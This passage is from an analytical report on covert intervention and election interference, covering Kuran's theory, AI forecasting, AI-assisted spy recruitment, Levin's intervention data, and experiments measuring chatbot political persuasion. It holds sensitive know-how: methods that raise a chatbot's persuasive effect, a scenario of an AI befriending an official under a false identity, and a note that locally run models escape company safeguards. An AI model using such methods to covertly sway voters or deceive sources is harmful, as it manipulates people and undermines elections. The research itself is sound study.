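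If the third citizen's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same bad day would have produced two protesters and no revolution. The two countries would have looked identical from outside the day before, and opinion in them would have been almost identical.

Surveys taken after the event fit the theory. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Seventy-six percent said it had taken them completely by surprise, and 5 percent said they had expected it. East Germany's secret police, with about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants, did not prevent it.

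The theory is better at explaining surprises than at predicting events, because researchers infer the thresholds after people have acted. Some of what happened in 1989 was visible in advance. Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue the governments of Eastern Europe, which lowered the risk of protest for everyone at once. Kuran accepts that such changes matter because they lower thresholds, but an observer cannot tell how close the first step is to setting off the second.

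Researchers can estimate private opinion across a whole population. Timothy Frye and three colleagues did this in Russia in early 2015 with a list experiment. They gave some people a list of politicians and others the same list with Vladimir Putin added, and asked only how many of the politicians they supported. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who supported Putin, without anyone having to reveal their own view. That share was about 80 percent, compared with 86 to 88 percent when interviewers asked directly. The gap suggests modest concealment at the time, though the experiment measured what people thought of Putin, not what they would have risked to remove him.

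Hidden preferences pass the test for an informational constraint, because a planner who knew everyone's threshold would know whom to persuade. But nobody has that information. Even the citizen in Kuran's example does not know that a bad day at a government office is coming, or how they will respond to it.

### What AI adds to analysis and forecasting

AI is most clearly useful for material that agencies have collected but nobody has read. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency intercepted two messages hinting at an attack the next day, but did not translate them until 12 September. The messages were too vague to have stopped anything, but the delay was typical. In Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the political scientist Amy Zegart described agencies that used to hunt for secrets and were now overwhelmed by data. She proposed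 letting AI sort public sources so that people could concentrate on what foreign leaders intend. Language models can now translate, transcribe and summarise such material cheaply.

The most useful records for a would-be intervener are those of the target's own security service. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, took police databases that included lists of alleged informants and recordings of tapped phone calls. Going through that much audio once took a large staff of linguists, but software can now do most of it. A foreign service could also learn from these files which dissidents the police were already watching, something the CIA never found out in Albania. Still, Alexander Lukashenko's government survived the leak, and officials who know their files have been stolen will change how they talk.

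Forecasting is easier to measure. Researchers use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models questions whose answers aren't known yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others from ongoing data series, such as whether a country will record more armed clashes than usual.

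The institute compares the models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The gap had been closing steadily, and the institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so it is reasonable to plan as if a government can now buy forecasts about as good as the best human forecasters', on any number of questions, within minutes.

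Such forecasts would improve on what planners had. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) cites a newspaper report that superforecasters did about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. If that is right, good judgement helped more than access to secrets on the questions both groups answered. But the answers to those questions would all become public within a year or so. No benchmark scores answers to a different kind of question, such as what a particular general thinks of the president.

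Researchers used statistical models to forecast coups and wars before they used language models. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues on the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force published a model that identified countries heading for civil war or a collapse of democracy two years ahead with more than 80 percent accuracy. It used only a few facts about each country: its type of government, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination.

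The accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because such crises are rare. Suppose 4 of 160 countries are heading for one, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of those countries and 80 percent of the rest. It will catch about three of the four and raise false alarms for about 31 others, so roughly one alarm in eleven is real. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), found that most of the accuracy in forecasting violence comes from knowing where violence has recently occurred. Predicting an outbreak in a peaceful country is much harder. They improved on chance even there by applying machine learning to millions of newspaper articles, which suggests AI can help, but their forecasts about any particular country were still wrong more often than right.

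An intervener also needs to predict how paying a general or arming exiles would change events, compared with doing nothing. Nobody can check such a forecast, because the intervener can only do one or the other, so neither people nor models get the steady correction that makes forecasters good. Past interventions are the nearest substitute, but there are few of each type.

AI can help a planner see that a government is brittle, and perhaps that it is more brittle than its neighbours, but predicting that it will fall this spring would require thresholds that nobody has measured. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, quotes another writer's view that no amount of data will let anyone forecast novel events in a competitive world. That is too strong as a general claim, since forecasters regularly beat chance on new political questions, but it does hold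 for the timing of the kind of revolt that Kuran describes.

### Recruiting agents with AI

An intelligence service cannot learn from data what a colonel has never written down or said on the phone. To learn that, it needs an agent, someone inside who will talk, and a case officer to find and persuade that person. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 for handing much of this work to software.

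SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* opens with a scene set in 2028 and written by a language model. An AI system notices a researcher in a foreign ministry whose anonymous posts suggest doubts about the work, and starts a conversation under a false identity. After a week it passes the relationship to a human officer. SCSP argues that AI could help in similar ways at every stage of recruitment. It could search public and commercial data for people with access and a grievance, build psychological profiles, and keep up hundreds of friendly conversations at once, while a human officer can manage only a few.

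The case rests on workshops with former officials and people from the AI industry, and on what the technology can do in principle. SCSP gives no count of agents recruited this way. Its closest evidence is a survey in which more than one person in three knew someone whom a chatbot had approached in an online scam. That is little evidence about officers, who may lose their lives if they answer a foreign intelligence service, whereas victims of romance scams lose money.

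SCSP writes that an AI could use conversation to build relationships that yield secrets, but it also describes winning someone's trust so that they betray their country as a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". It warns that a source who found out that a trusted friend was a machine might stop cooperating, and it wants a human to make the final decision to recruit.

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served as a CIA case officer in Latin America, expects human sources to matter more as AI improves. One reason is that good satellite images and cheap analysis stop giving any state an advantage once every state can buy them, while a state with a well-placed human source still has information that its rivals lack. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models once outperformed experienced bettors but became so common that instinct was profitable again.

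Another reason is deception. Mulligan imagines a country that hides its real phone calls among ten times as many convincing fakes. An eavesdropper could collect all of them and be worse informed than before, but a human agent might know which calls were real. Old methods, such as leaving a package in an agreed spot, also become useful again if people can no longer trust what they see on a screen.

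Mulligan thinks AI already rivals people at persuasion in narrow settings, and would use it to coach officers before meetings and to screen strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets. SCSP thinks only human sources can reliably reveal what leaders intend. Their positions are close, and differ mainly over the first approach to a potential source, which SCSP would often leave to a machine.

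Neither considers whether an agent recruited this way would help to overthrow a government. Mulligan sets covert action aside, saying only that AI will affect it profoundly. An official who passes on documents can work alone and stop at any time, but an officer who joins a plot has to believe that the foreign sponsor is real and will keep its promises. Mulligan argues that as machines get better at persuading, it becomes rational to discount whatever they send, and this applies to the plotter as much as to the case officer. An officer who gets a sympathetic message from a stranger also has to consider that their own security service may have sent it. SCSP expects rival services to use AI to search their own ranks for the vulnerable people whom Western systems are looking for, and a service that finds a discontented officer first can transfer or arrest them.

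Fabricated intelligence may be the most direct way AI harms regime change efforts. Mulligan warns that AI lets an agent with no real access invent a steady supply of plausible reports, with forged photographs and documents. Making up a convincing source used to take unusual talent or the help of an intelligence service. Exiles and rebel leaders have always had reasons to exaggerate their following, and even when reports came by hand-keyed radio, the Albanian teams' claimed "networks" of 300 people went unconfirmed. A leader who wants money and weapons can now back the same claim with membership lists, local newspapers and recorded testimony from people who do not exist, and the sponsor would have to send someone there in person to check it.

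## What foreign interference has done to elections

Helping one side win an election had the best record of any covert method in the Cold War, succeeding in 12 of 16 American attempts. That count does not show how many votes the help added. Estimating that requires comparing many elections with foreign interference to many similar ones without it.

### The record since 1946

Foreign powers have tried to pick other countries' leaders for about as long as there have been elections. In *Inside Jobs*, a late 2025 interview from the Ralph Bunche Institute, the political scientist Dov Levin says that European powers meddled in the choice of popes and Polish kings, and that the framers of the US constitution worried the same would happen to them.

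*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) introduced a dataset of known partisan electoral interventions by the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) between 1946 and 2000. An act counts only if the intervening power meant it to affect the result and spent or risked something on it, such as money or prestige. Training one party's campaign staff counts, but praising a candidate or sending neutral observers does not.

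About two thirds of these interventions were secret, so a search of newspapers would have missed most of them. Levin started from lists of alleged CIA operations and checked each case against declassified files, congressional inquiries and memoirs. His main source for Soviet interventions was notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, smuggled to the West.

The search produced 117 interventions in 60 countries, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. Italy was the most frequent target, with twelve. One or both powers intervened in about one in nine of the 938 competitive national elections held during the same years. An election counted as competitive, roughly, if the winner took less than 75 percent of the vote.

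Levin, in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), argues that the list is unlikely to leave out mainly failures or mainly successes, because many cases were revealed by people neither government controlled. Mitrokhin's notes exposed a failed Soviet effort to help Indira Gandhi in India in 1977, and a former CIA officer's unauthorised memoir described a failed American one in Indonesia in 1955. A larger gap is that the data leave out interference by all other countries. China, France or Cuba may have interfered in some elections that the data count as free of interference, which would make the comparison less accurate.

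### How many votes foreign help moves

Levin estimated how foreign intervention affects the governing party's share of the vote. The main variable is 1 if Washington or Moscow helped that party, −1 if either helped a challenger, and 0 if neither intervened. The regression controls for other things that affect the governing party's vote, including its share at the previous election, economic growth, trade, national wealth, the number of parties, and whether a sitting president is running again. If foreign help works, the governing party should do better than these factors predict when it receives help, and worse when a challenger does.

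Across 698 elections in 121 countries, foreign help added an average of 3.2 percentage points to the vote share of the side that got it. An extra percentage point of economic growth per head added only about 0.4, so help from a great power raised a government's vote share as much as eight extra points of growth. A three-point gain taken directly from the other side can overturn a lead of nearly six points. Levin calculates that such a swing would have changed the winner in 7 of the 14 US presidential elections from 1960 to 2012.

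The estimates differ by type of help. The ranges in the table come from Levin's standard errors.

| Type of help | Effect on vote share (points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All interventions | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |
| Open only | +5.4 | +1.0 to +9.9 |
| Secret only | +2.3 | −0.5 to +5.0 |
| Open and secret together | −10.1 | −22.1 to +1.8 |

The range for secret help includes zero, so this model does not establish that secret help worked. Some of Levin's other models give slightly higher, statistically significant estimates, and together the models are best read as showing a small positive effect. Open help's 3.2-point advantage over secret help is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, the range for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 points.

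Only ten interventions mixed the two kinds of help, and many of the candidates involved were already struggling. Boris Yeltsin was polling at 8 percent before the United States intervened to help him win Russia's 1996 election.

Levin argues that open help should work better than secret help because a threat or promise can sway voters only if they hear about it, and because a secret sponsor has to keep its spending small enough to hide. But the choice between the two is not random either, since the party receiving help usually tells the foreign power which kind its voters would tolerate. In Thailand in 1969, the side that Washington funded insisted on secrecy and warned that "a leak would destroy them", while Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, pressed for open American support in 1953. Secret help therefore tends to go to countries where voters dislike the foreign power, and elections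 there would be harder to influence by any method.

In a country's founding election, meaning its first competitive one or its first after a long dictatorship, foreign help hurt the party it was meant to help. *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a chapter of Levin's later book *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, puts the average loss at 6.7 points. In the interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, Levin says that the local party has never fought an election, so it asks for the wrong things and the foreign power supplies them. If so, the harm comes from a lack of information that is hard to fix, because there are no earlier elections from which a party, a foreign adviser or an AI model could learn what persuades those voters.

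The original data on Partisan Electoral Intervention by the Great Powers (PEIG) end in 2000. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended them to 2014 and searched again for cases the first version had missed. The number of recorded interventions rose by 37.4 percent, to about 160, and the share of elections affected rose to one in eight. Levin repeated one of the main tests on the larger dataset and found that the effect had not changed after the Cold War. The new data stop before the Russian operation in the 2016 American election, so they cannot show whether social media changed anything.

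### What could be wrong with the estimate

Levin thinks foreign powers rarely back candidates who are going to win anyway just to earn their gratitude, because a likely winner has little reason to accept help that brings obligations and could prove embarrassing later. Before the Venezuelan election of 1958, Washington discovered that Moscow was secretly helping one side and offered to help another major candidate, who felt sure of winning and refused. Foreign powers also avoid hopeless candidates, partly because they will have to deal with the winner, so they mostly intervene in close races, where a little help can matter most.

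The American record only partly fits this argument, since front-runners in France, Italy and Japan accepted CIA money anyway.

Levin tested the idea with matching, which compares elections with foreign help to elections without it that were similar on measures such as economic growth, and drops the rest. In the 139 elections that remained, the estimated effect was 3.5 points, slightly larger than before. This is somewhat reassuring, but growth is a weak guide to who is about to win, and good opinion polls do not exist for many of these elections. Matching also cannot correct for things nobody recorded, such as an ambassador's private sense that one party was gaining ground.

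A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) judged that it is extremely difficult to separate the effect of an intervention from everything else that influences voters, including in Levin's own tests. In *Why Do States Intervene in the Elections of Others?* (2020), Bubeck, Jager and colleagues argue that which elections states target depends on how divided the government and the opposition are. Sharp division might also change how voters behave, so elections with and without foreign help may differ for reasons other than the help itself.

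Rival interventions could also cancel each other out. Officials often later justified their own interference in elections by pointing to the other side's, but Levin found only seven elections in which Washington backed one side and Moscow another. He left those seven out of the estimate, so 3.2 points is the average effect of help that the other superpower did not oppose. That average would probably be lower if cheap AI tools brought more rival interventions.

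The estimate also depends on a willing local partner. In the interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, Levin calls most interventions "inside jobs" because the foreign power relies on a local party to tell it which voters matter and what they want to hear. Without such a partner, it usually stays out. The 3.2 points therefore measure the combined effect of foreign resources and local knowledge, and a foreign power acting alone would probably achieve less.

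Levin also applies the results to individual elections. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, Levin's short summary of the research, describes Yugoslavia in 2000, where the United States backed Vojislav Kostunica against President Slobodan Milosevic and publicly promised to lift sanctions if Milosevic lost. Kostunica won outright with 51.7 percent. Without American help, Kostunica would have received 46.5 percent and Milosevic 43.4, according to the model, an unclear result that Milosevic might have been able to steal. The calculation subtracts an average effect from a single result, so it cannot show whether American help in Yugoslavia was stronger or weaker than average.

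### What foreign powers supply

In the interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, Levin describes several ways foreign powers help a candidate. They give campaigns cash, vehicles or newsprint, either directly or through groups that only look independent. They send pollsters and strategists, and train party workers to get supporters to the polls. They raise or cut aid just before the vote. They also make political concessions that voters care about. Levin reports that Moscow gave up a military base in Finland before the 1956 election there, and that the United States tried to help Adenauer in 1953 partly by enabling the release of convicted Nazi war criminals.

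Open threats and promises are among the most common methods of interference, appearing in more than 30 percent of cases since the Cold War. They do not always work. In 2013 an American official warned Kenyans that electing Uhuru Kenyatta, who faced charges at the International Criminal Court, would have consequences, but he won.

Dirty tricks include forged documents, leaks of real ones, and payments to minor candidates to split a rival's vote. The Russian operation in the 2016 American election combined stolen emails with false stories. Some tricks do not depend on persuasion. According to Levin, someone drugged a candidate in the Philippines in 1953 just before a press conference. In Guyana in 1968, the CIA helped the prime minister, Forbes Burnham, register tens of thousands of fake overseas voters, reportedly including horses.

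AI could do some of this work cheaply, such as writing leaflets and false stories, analysing polls and giving the kind of advice that consultants sell. Levin doubts that leaflets and false stories were ever scarce, and told the Ralph Bunche Institute that "the bottleneck is knowing which fake news changes votes". Software may ease that bottleneck by testing many messages and keeping the ones that work. AI would help less with other methods of interference. It cannot hand back a military base, and it can only help to move campaign money that someone else has provided. Levin thinks the main new danger is that hackers could change the vote count through voting machines or online voting.

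### Italy in 1948

American officials feared that an alliance of communists and socialists, which the Soviet Union supported, would win Italy's parliamentary election in April 1948. The United States secretly funded the Christian Democrats and also tried to sway voters publicly. Secretary of State George Marshall warned that American aid would stop if the communists won. The United States, Britain and France declared that the disputed city of Trieste should return to Italy, and Italian Americans wrote to relatives in Italy urging them to vote against the communists. The political scientist Dov Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the American intervention cost the equivalent of about $2.9 billion today.

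The Christian Democrats won 48.5 percent of the vote, against 31 percent for the left-wing alliance. Levin records that Palmiro Togliatti, the communist leader, blamed "brutal foreign intervention". If American help had the average effect of open help, it moved 5.4 points from the left to the Christian Democrats. Without it they would still have led by about 43 percent to 36, but they would probably have lost the absolute majority of seats that let them dominate the next parliament. This estimate is rough, since Levin's average leaves out elections in which both superpowers took sides.

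The most powerful American message was a warning that aid could stop, which any Italian newspaper could have written. It was powerful because Washington controlled the aid. Better persuasion might have spread the warning more widely, but a state with nothing to withhold could not have made it.

### Chile in 1964

In Chile's 1964 presidential election, the United States backed Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat, against Salvador Allende, a socialist with communist support. Estimates of US spending differ because they include different funds. At a hearing of the Church Committee, the US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, staff testified that Frei's party spent about $6 million and that the CIA provided slightly more than half. The CIA's share was about one dollar for each of Chile's three million voters.

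The journalist Seymour Hersh puts the figure much higher in *The Price of Power*, writing that the United States sent at least $20 million, or about $8 a voter, to support Frei in 1963 and 1964. Much of it went through the Agency for International Development, the government's foreign aid agency, and some reached Catholic organisations that opposed communism. His estimate therefore covers the whole American effort, most of which never passed through Frei's campaign.

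Even the smaller sum was very large for Chile. Staff told the Church Committee that the same spending per person in the United States would have been about $60 million, more than twice the $25 million that the two main American presidential candidates together spent in 1964.

The CIA paid for radio, posters, opinion polls and organisers. A group it funded soon broadcast 20 radio spots a day in Santiago and on 44 provincial stations, and handed out 3,000 posters a day. Its propaganda, aimed particularly at women, warned of Soviet tanks and Cuban firing squads. Other projects organised slum dwellers, peasants and trade unionists. Levin adds that the American effort included public works for particular groups of voters and frozen meat smuggled in to relieve a shortage before the election.

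The CIA thought the scare campaign was its most effective work for Frei, and AI would now make that part the cheapest. But nobody measured the campaign's effect separately from that of the money, the organisers or the meat.

Frei won with 56 percent to Allende's 39. John McCone, the CIA's director, thought that without covert support Frei would have gained "at most, a bare plurality". Lockhart (2019), in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?*, instead gives most of the credit to Chilean politicians. In March 1964 a left-wing candidate won a by-election in Curicó, a conservative area, with 39 percent of the vote because the right and the Christian Democrats split the rest. Alarmed, the Conservative and Liberal parties abandoned their own presidential candidate and backed Frei, who made no concessions in return. Lockhart thinks this coalition alone could count on at least half the electorate.

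*Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973*, a 1975 Church Committee staff report, gives the same account of the by-election. The size of Frei's lead supports Lockhart's view, and McCone's estimate partly supports it too. When no candidate won a majority, the Chilean Congress chose between the top two, and in both 1958 and 1970 it picked the leader. If Frei had won only a plurality, he would probably still have become president, with a weaker mandate.

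The money did let Frei campaign harder. Lockhart reports that Frei could spend about $100,000 a month without American help and $300,000 with it, and that he asked the embassy for $1 million. According to the National Security Archive, when the United States made its first covert payments to the Christian Democrats in April 1962, it hid the source even from Frei. Secrecy had loosened since then.

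In the next presidential election, in 1970, the CIA spent about $1 million on what it called a spoiling operation against Allende. Staff told the Church Committee that the agency again used a scare campaign, with posters warning that Allende would destroy religion and family life. This time it did not fund a candidate, poll extensively or organise voters. Allende won by 36 percent to 35. The lack of candidate funding and voter organising may not explain the result, because the right and the Christian Democrats had also gone back to running separate candidates. But the propaganda did not make up for that division, even in a close race.

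### Romania and Moldova

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 23 percent. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote two days before the runoff, relying on declassified intelligence files. The files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become active shortly before the election, and payments to people who promoted Georgescu.

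The files compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but contained little direct proof that Moscow had run it. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced some of the influencer campaign's funding to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. If that is right, a domestic party paid for part of Georgescu's online boost by mistake.

Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign moved. Georgescu finished nearly four points ahead of the third-placed candidate, so a 2.3-point boost, the average for secret interventions, would not by itself explain how he reached the runoff. An online campaign might have a larger effect in a crowded race where many voters have not heard of the candidate. The polls suggest an unusually late surge, but they could have missed existing support.

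Later events suggest that much of that support was real. Officials barred Georgescu from running again, and George Simion, another nationalist, took about 41 percent in the first round of the new election in May 2025. Simion then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46 percent to 54. Anger at the annulment probably added to Simion's vote, so the result doesn't show how much support Georgescu would have had without the TikTok accounts. But it shows that a nationalist could win far more votes than Georgescu had, even after the authorities had exposed the campaign and were watching for another.

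In Moldova, the interference relied on cash as well as online propaganda. On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted in a presidential election and in a referendum on writing the goal of joining the European Union into the constitution. Police accused Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, of running a network that had sent about 130,000 people money for their votes. The pro-European side won the referendum by fewer than 11,000 votes. Two weeks later, Maia Sandu, the pro-European president, won a second term with 55 percent of the vote.

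The recipients made up almost 9 percent of those who voted in the referendum. If the money brought one in ten of them to vote No when they would otherwise have stayed at home, it cut the margin by 13,000 votes, which is more than the final margin. So it is quite plausible that the scheme nearly worked. But some people will have taken the money and voted as they liked, or would have voted No without being paid, and the secret ballot makes it hard for anyone, including the person paying, to check how they voted.

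Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, Moldovan authorities again reported vote buying and paid networks posting pro-Russian material. They made arrests and kept some pro-Russian parties off the ballot. Sandu's party won about 50 percent of the vote and a majority of seats. The pro-Russian side lost, but the arrests, the exclusions and voters' fear of Russia after its invasion of Ukraine all affected the outcome, and there is no good estimate of the propaganda's effect. AI can produce the posts very cheaply, but paying 130,000 people still takes a lot of money, a way to transfer it, and recruiters whom the police can arrest.

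### Open American support since 2025

The United States now often takes sides in public. In *U.S. Political Interventionism Under Trump*, Carothers and Stuenkel (2025) examined ten countries where the second Trump administration had interfered by September 2025, mostly by supporting right-wing politicians. They judge that the results "ranged from neutral to negative". American tariffs and sanctions over the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro seem to have raised support for his rival, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In Romania, American backing did not noticeably help Simion. The possible exception is Poland, where the administration's favoured candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in June 2025 by less than two percentage points.

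Levin found that open help works, but he was mostly measuring something different. He does not count praise or criticism as an intervention unless a concrete threat or promise comes with it. In most of the countries that Carothers and Stuenkel describe, American officials did little more than make statements. Their evidence is also a reading of polls and election results in a handful of countries, without a comparison group. It does support the view that a foreign government's opinion, without a threat or promise, does little to help a candidate and may even lose them votes.

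Two later cases more closely resemble the interventions in Levin's data. Before Argentina's legislative elections in October 2025, the United States promised nearly $20 billion to support the peso, and Trump threatened to withdraw the help if President Javier Milei's party lost. The party won decisively. Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the sums were among the largest ever attached to an election, and that words alone would probably not have been enough because the currency was in such trouble. The United States also bought about $1.5 billion in pesos before the vote, so any effect on voters may have come as much from a steadier currency as from the threat.

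In Honduras, Trump endorsed Nasry Asfura, a conservative, a few days before the presidential election of November 2025 and threatened to cut off American money if Asfura lost. After more than three weeks of counting, officials declared Asfura the winner by less than one percentage point. An effect far smaller than Levin's average would have been enough to decide that race, but no one has published a reliable estimate of how many Hondurans changed their vote because of Trump's intervention.

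## How far AI can shift voters

A conversation with an AI model is easier to study than a propaganda campaign like the CIA's in Chile, because researchers can give it to some people and withhold it from others. Since 2024, such experiments have included more than 100,000 people. The measured shift in opinion ranges from about 1 point to more than 20, and much of the variation depends on whether participants were paid to stay for the whole argument.

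### How persuasion experiments work

In the usual experiment, people rate how strongly they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups. The treatment group chats with an AI model instructed to argue for the statement, while the control group chats with a model about something harmless. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only in the conversation they had. If the treatment group averages 58 afterward and the control group 50, the conversation moved opinion by 8 points.

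Researchers report these effects in three units that are easy to confuse. Points on a 0–100 scale measure how far the average opinion moved, so an eight-point shift may mean that everybody warmed slightly to a policy and nobody changed sides. Percentage points of support measure how many people changed sides, which translates into votes. Some researchers instead divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the exact middle of the population to ahead of 64 percent of it, while a shift of 0.034 would move them ahead of 51 percent.

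Random assignment can show that the conversation caused the change, but not how many people would have had such a conversation without being paid. Most experiments also take the second rating within minutes of the last message.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive than its message.

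The researchers varied one thing at a time to see what raised the effect:

- Size. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
- Later training. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently afterwards, were 3.5 points apart.
- Choosing replies. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would move the listener most. Using it added 2.3 points to freely downloadable models, but less than 1 point to commercial ones.
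- Instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence gave 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.
- Personal information. Giving the model the listener's views, age, party and similar details added 0.4 points on average, and no version of this added more than 1 point.

Selecting the most persuasive replies raised one small downloadable model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop. An intelligence service could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's consent, and the rules companies build into their own models would not stop it.

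Data stolen from a population may help a state's intelligence service find a discontented official, but it seems to add little to a political argument with an ordinary voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader. They found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the larger British experiments.

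The models were also less accurate when set up to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims the models made and rated 81 percent of them accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimate that combining all the methods that increased persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, but that about 30 percent of the claims would be wrong.

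The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When told to invent information, one model made more false claims but persuaded no better. The number of checkable claims predicted the persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were true. A foreign operator would therefore gain little by lying in these conversations, and journalists could expose any invented statistics.

Telling a model to supply facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models this instruction and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. An operator would have to test the instruction again on each model, with people similar to the intended voters.

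### AI against human persuaders

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with human advocates. Their two experiments covered 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the same question with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

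The chatbots persuaded 13.6 percent of people to switch sides on the minimum wage. A human advocate persuaded 5.9 percent, a figure the researchers took from an earlier experiment and adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

The chatbots had more time to make their case than the one-minute video, and in a typical conversation the model wrote 614 words over seven exchanges. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, political advertising realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. If a one-minute video can produce a 13.5-point shift in a survey, surveys of this kind record much larger effects than campaigns achieve, and chatbot results from the same surveys should be scaled down similarly.

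A fairer comparison has humans and AI persuade people through the same text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers in the expert groups could win £1,000. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points on the 0–100 scale, the canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

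The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to the coached debaters' message length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI had been producing nearly 300 words almost at once. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

A covert operator who wants a chatbot to pass as a neighbour or a fellow student has to make it type like one, which would take away most of its advantage over a skilled person in a single conversation. The chatbot would still have the advantage of scale, because no state could hire a hundred thousand elite debaters.

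The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an amount too small to detect.

### Candidates in real elections

People hold firmer views about presidents than about college fees. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during three real campaigns. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and said before and after how they would vote if the election were that day. The table gives the difference between people who heard the case for a candidate and those who heard the case for the rival.

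| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Difference in share choosing that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

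These figures overstate what one side's chatbot can do, because the comparison group heard the opposite argument. Comparing the same people's answers before and after the conversation comes closer to the effect of a single campaign. By that measure, the chatbots added 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, roughly four times the usual effect of an advertisement. But one of the researchers told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect". About a third of the shift remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai.

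The results probably differ between countries because Americans had been hearing about Trump for years. The shift was larger still on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which few people had thought about. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against the proposal. Among the 193 participants without a strong view beforehand, those who heard arguments for it ended up 22.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who heard arguments against it. A chatbot would therefore help an intervener more in a referendum on an obscure question, or a contest between little-known candidates, than in a race between two famous politicians.

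The chatbots also affected how likely people said they were to vote, though less reliably. In the United States, people who heard the case for the candidate they already supported rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher than people who heard the case for the rival. In Canada there was no reliable effect overall.

Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A hidden persuader might do better because people wouldn't be on guard, or worse because they wouldn't have agreed to listen.

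### Opinions and actions

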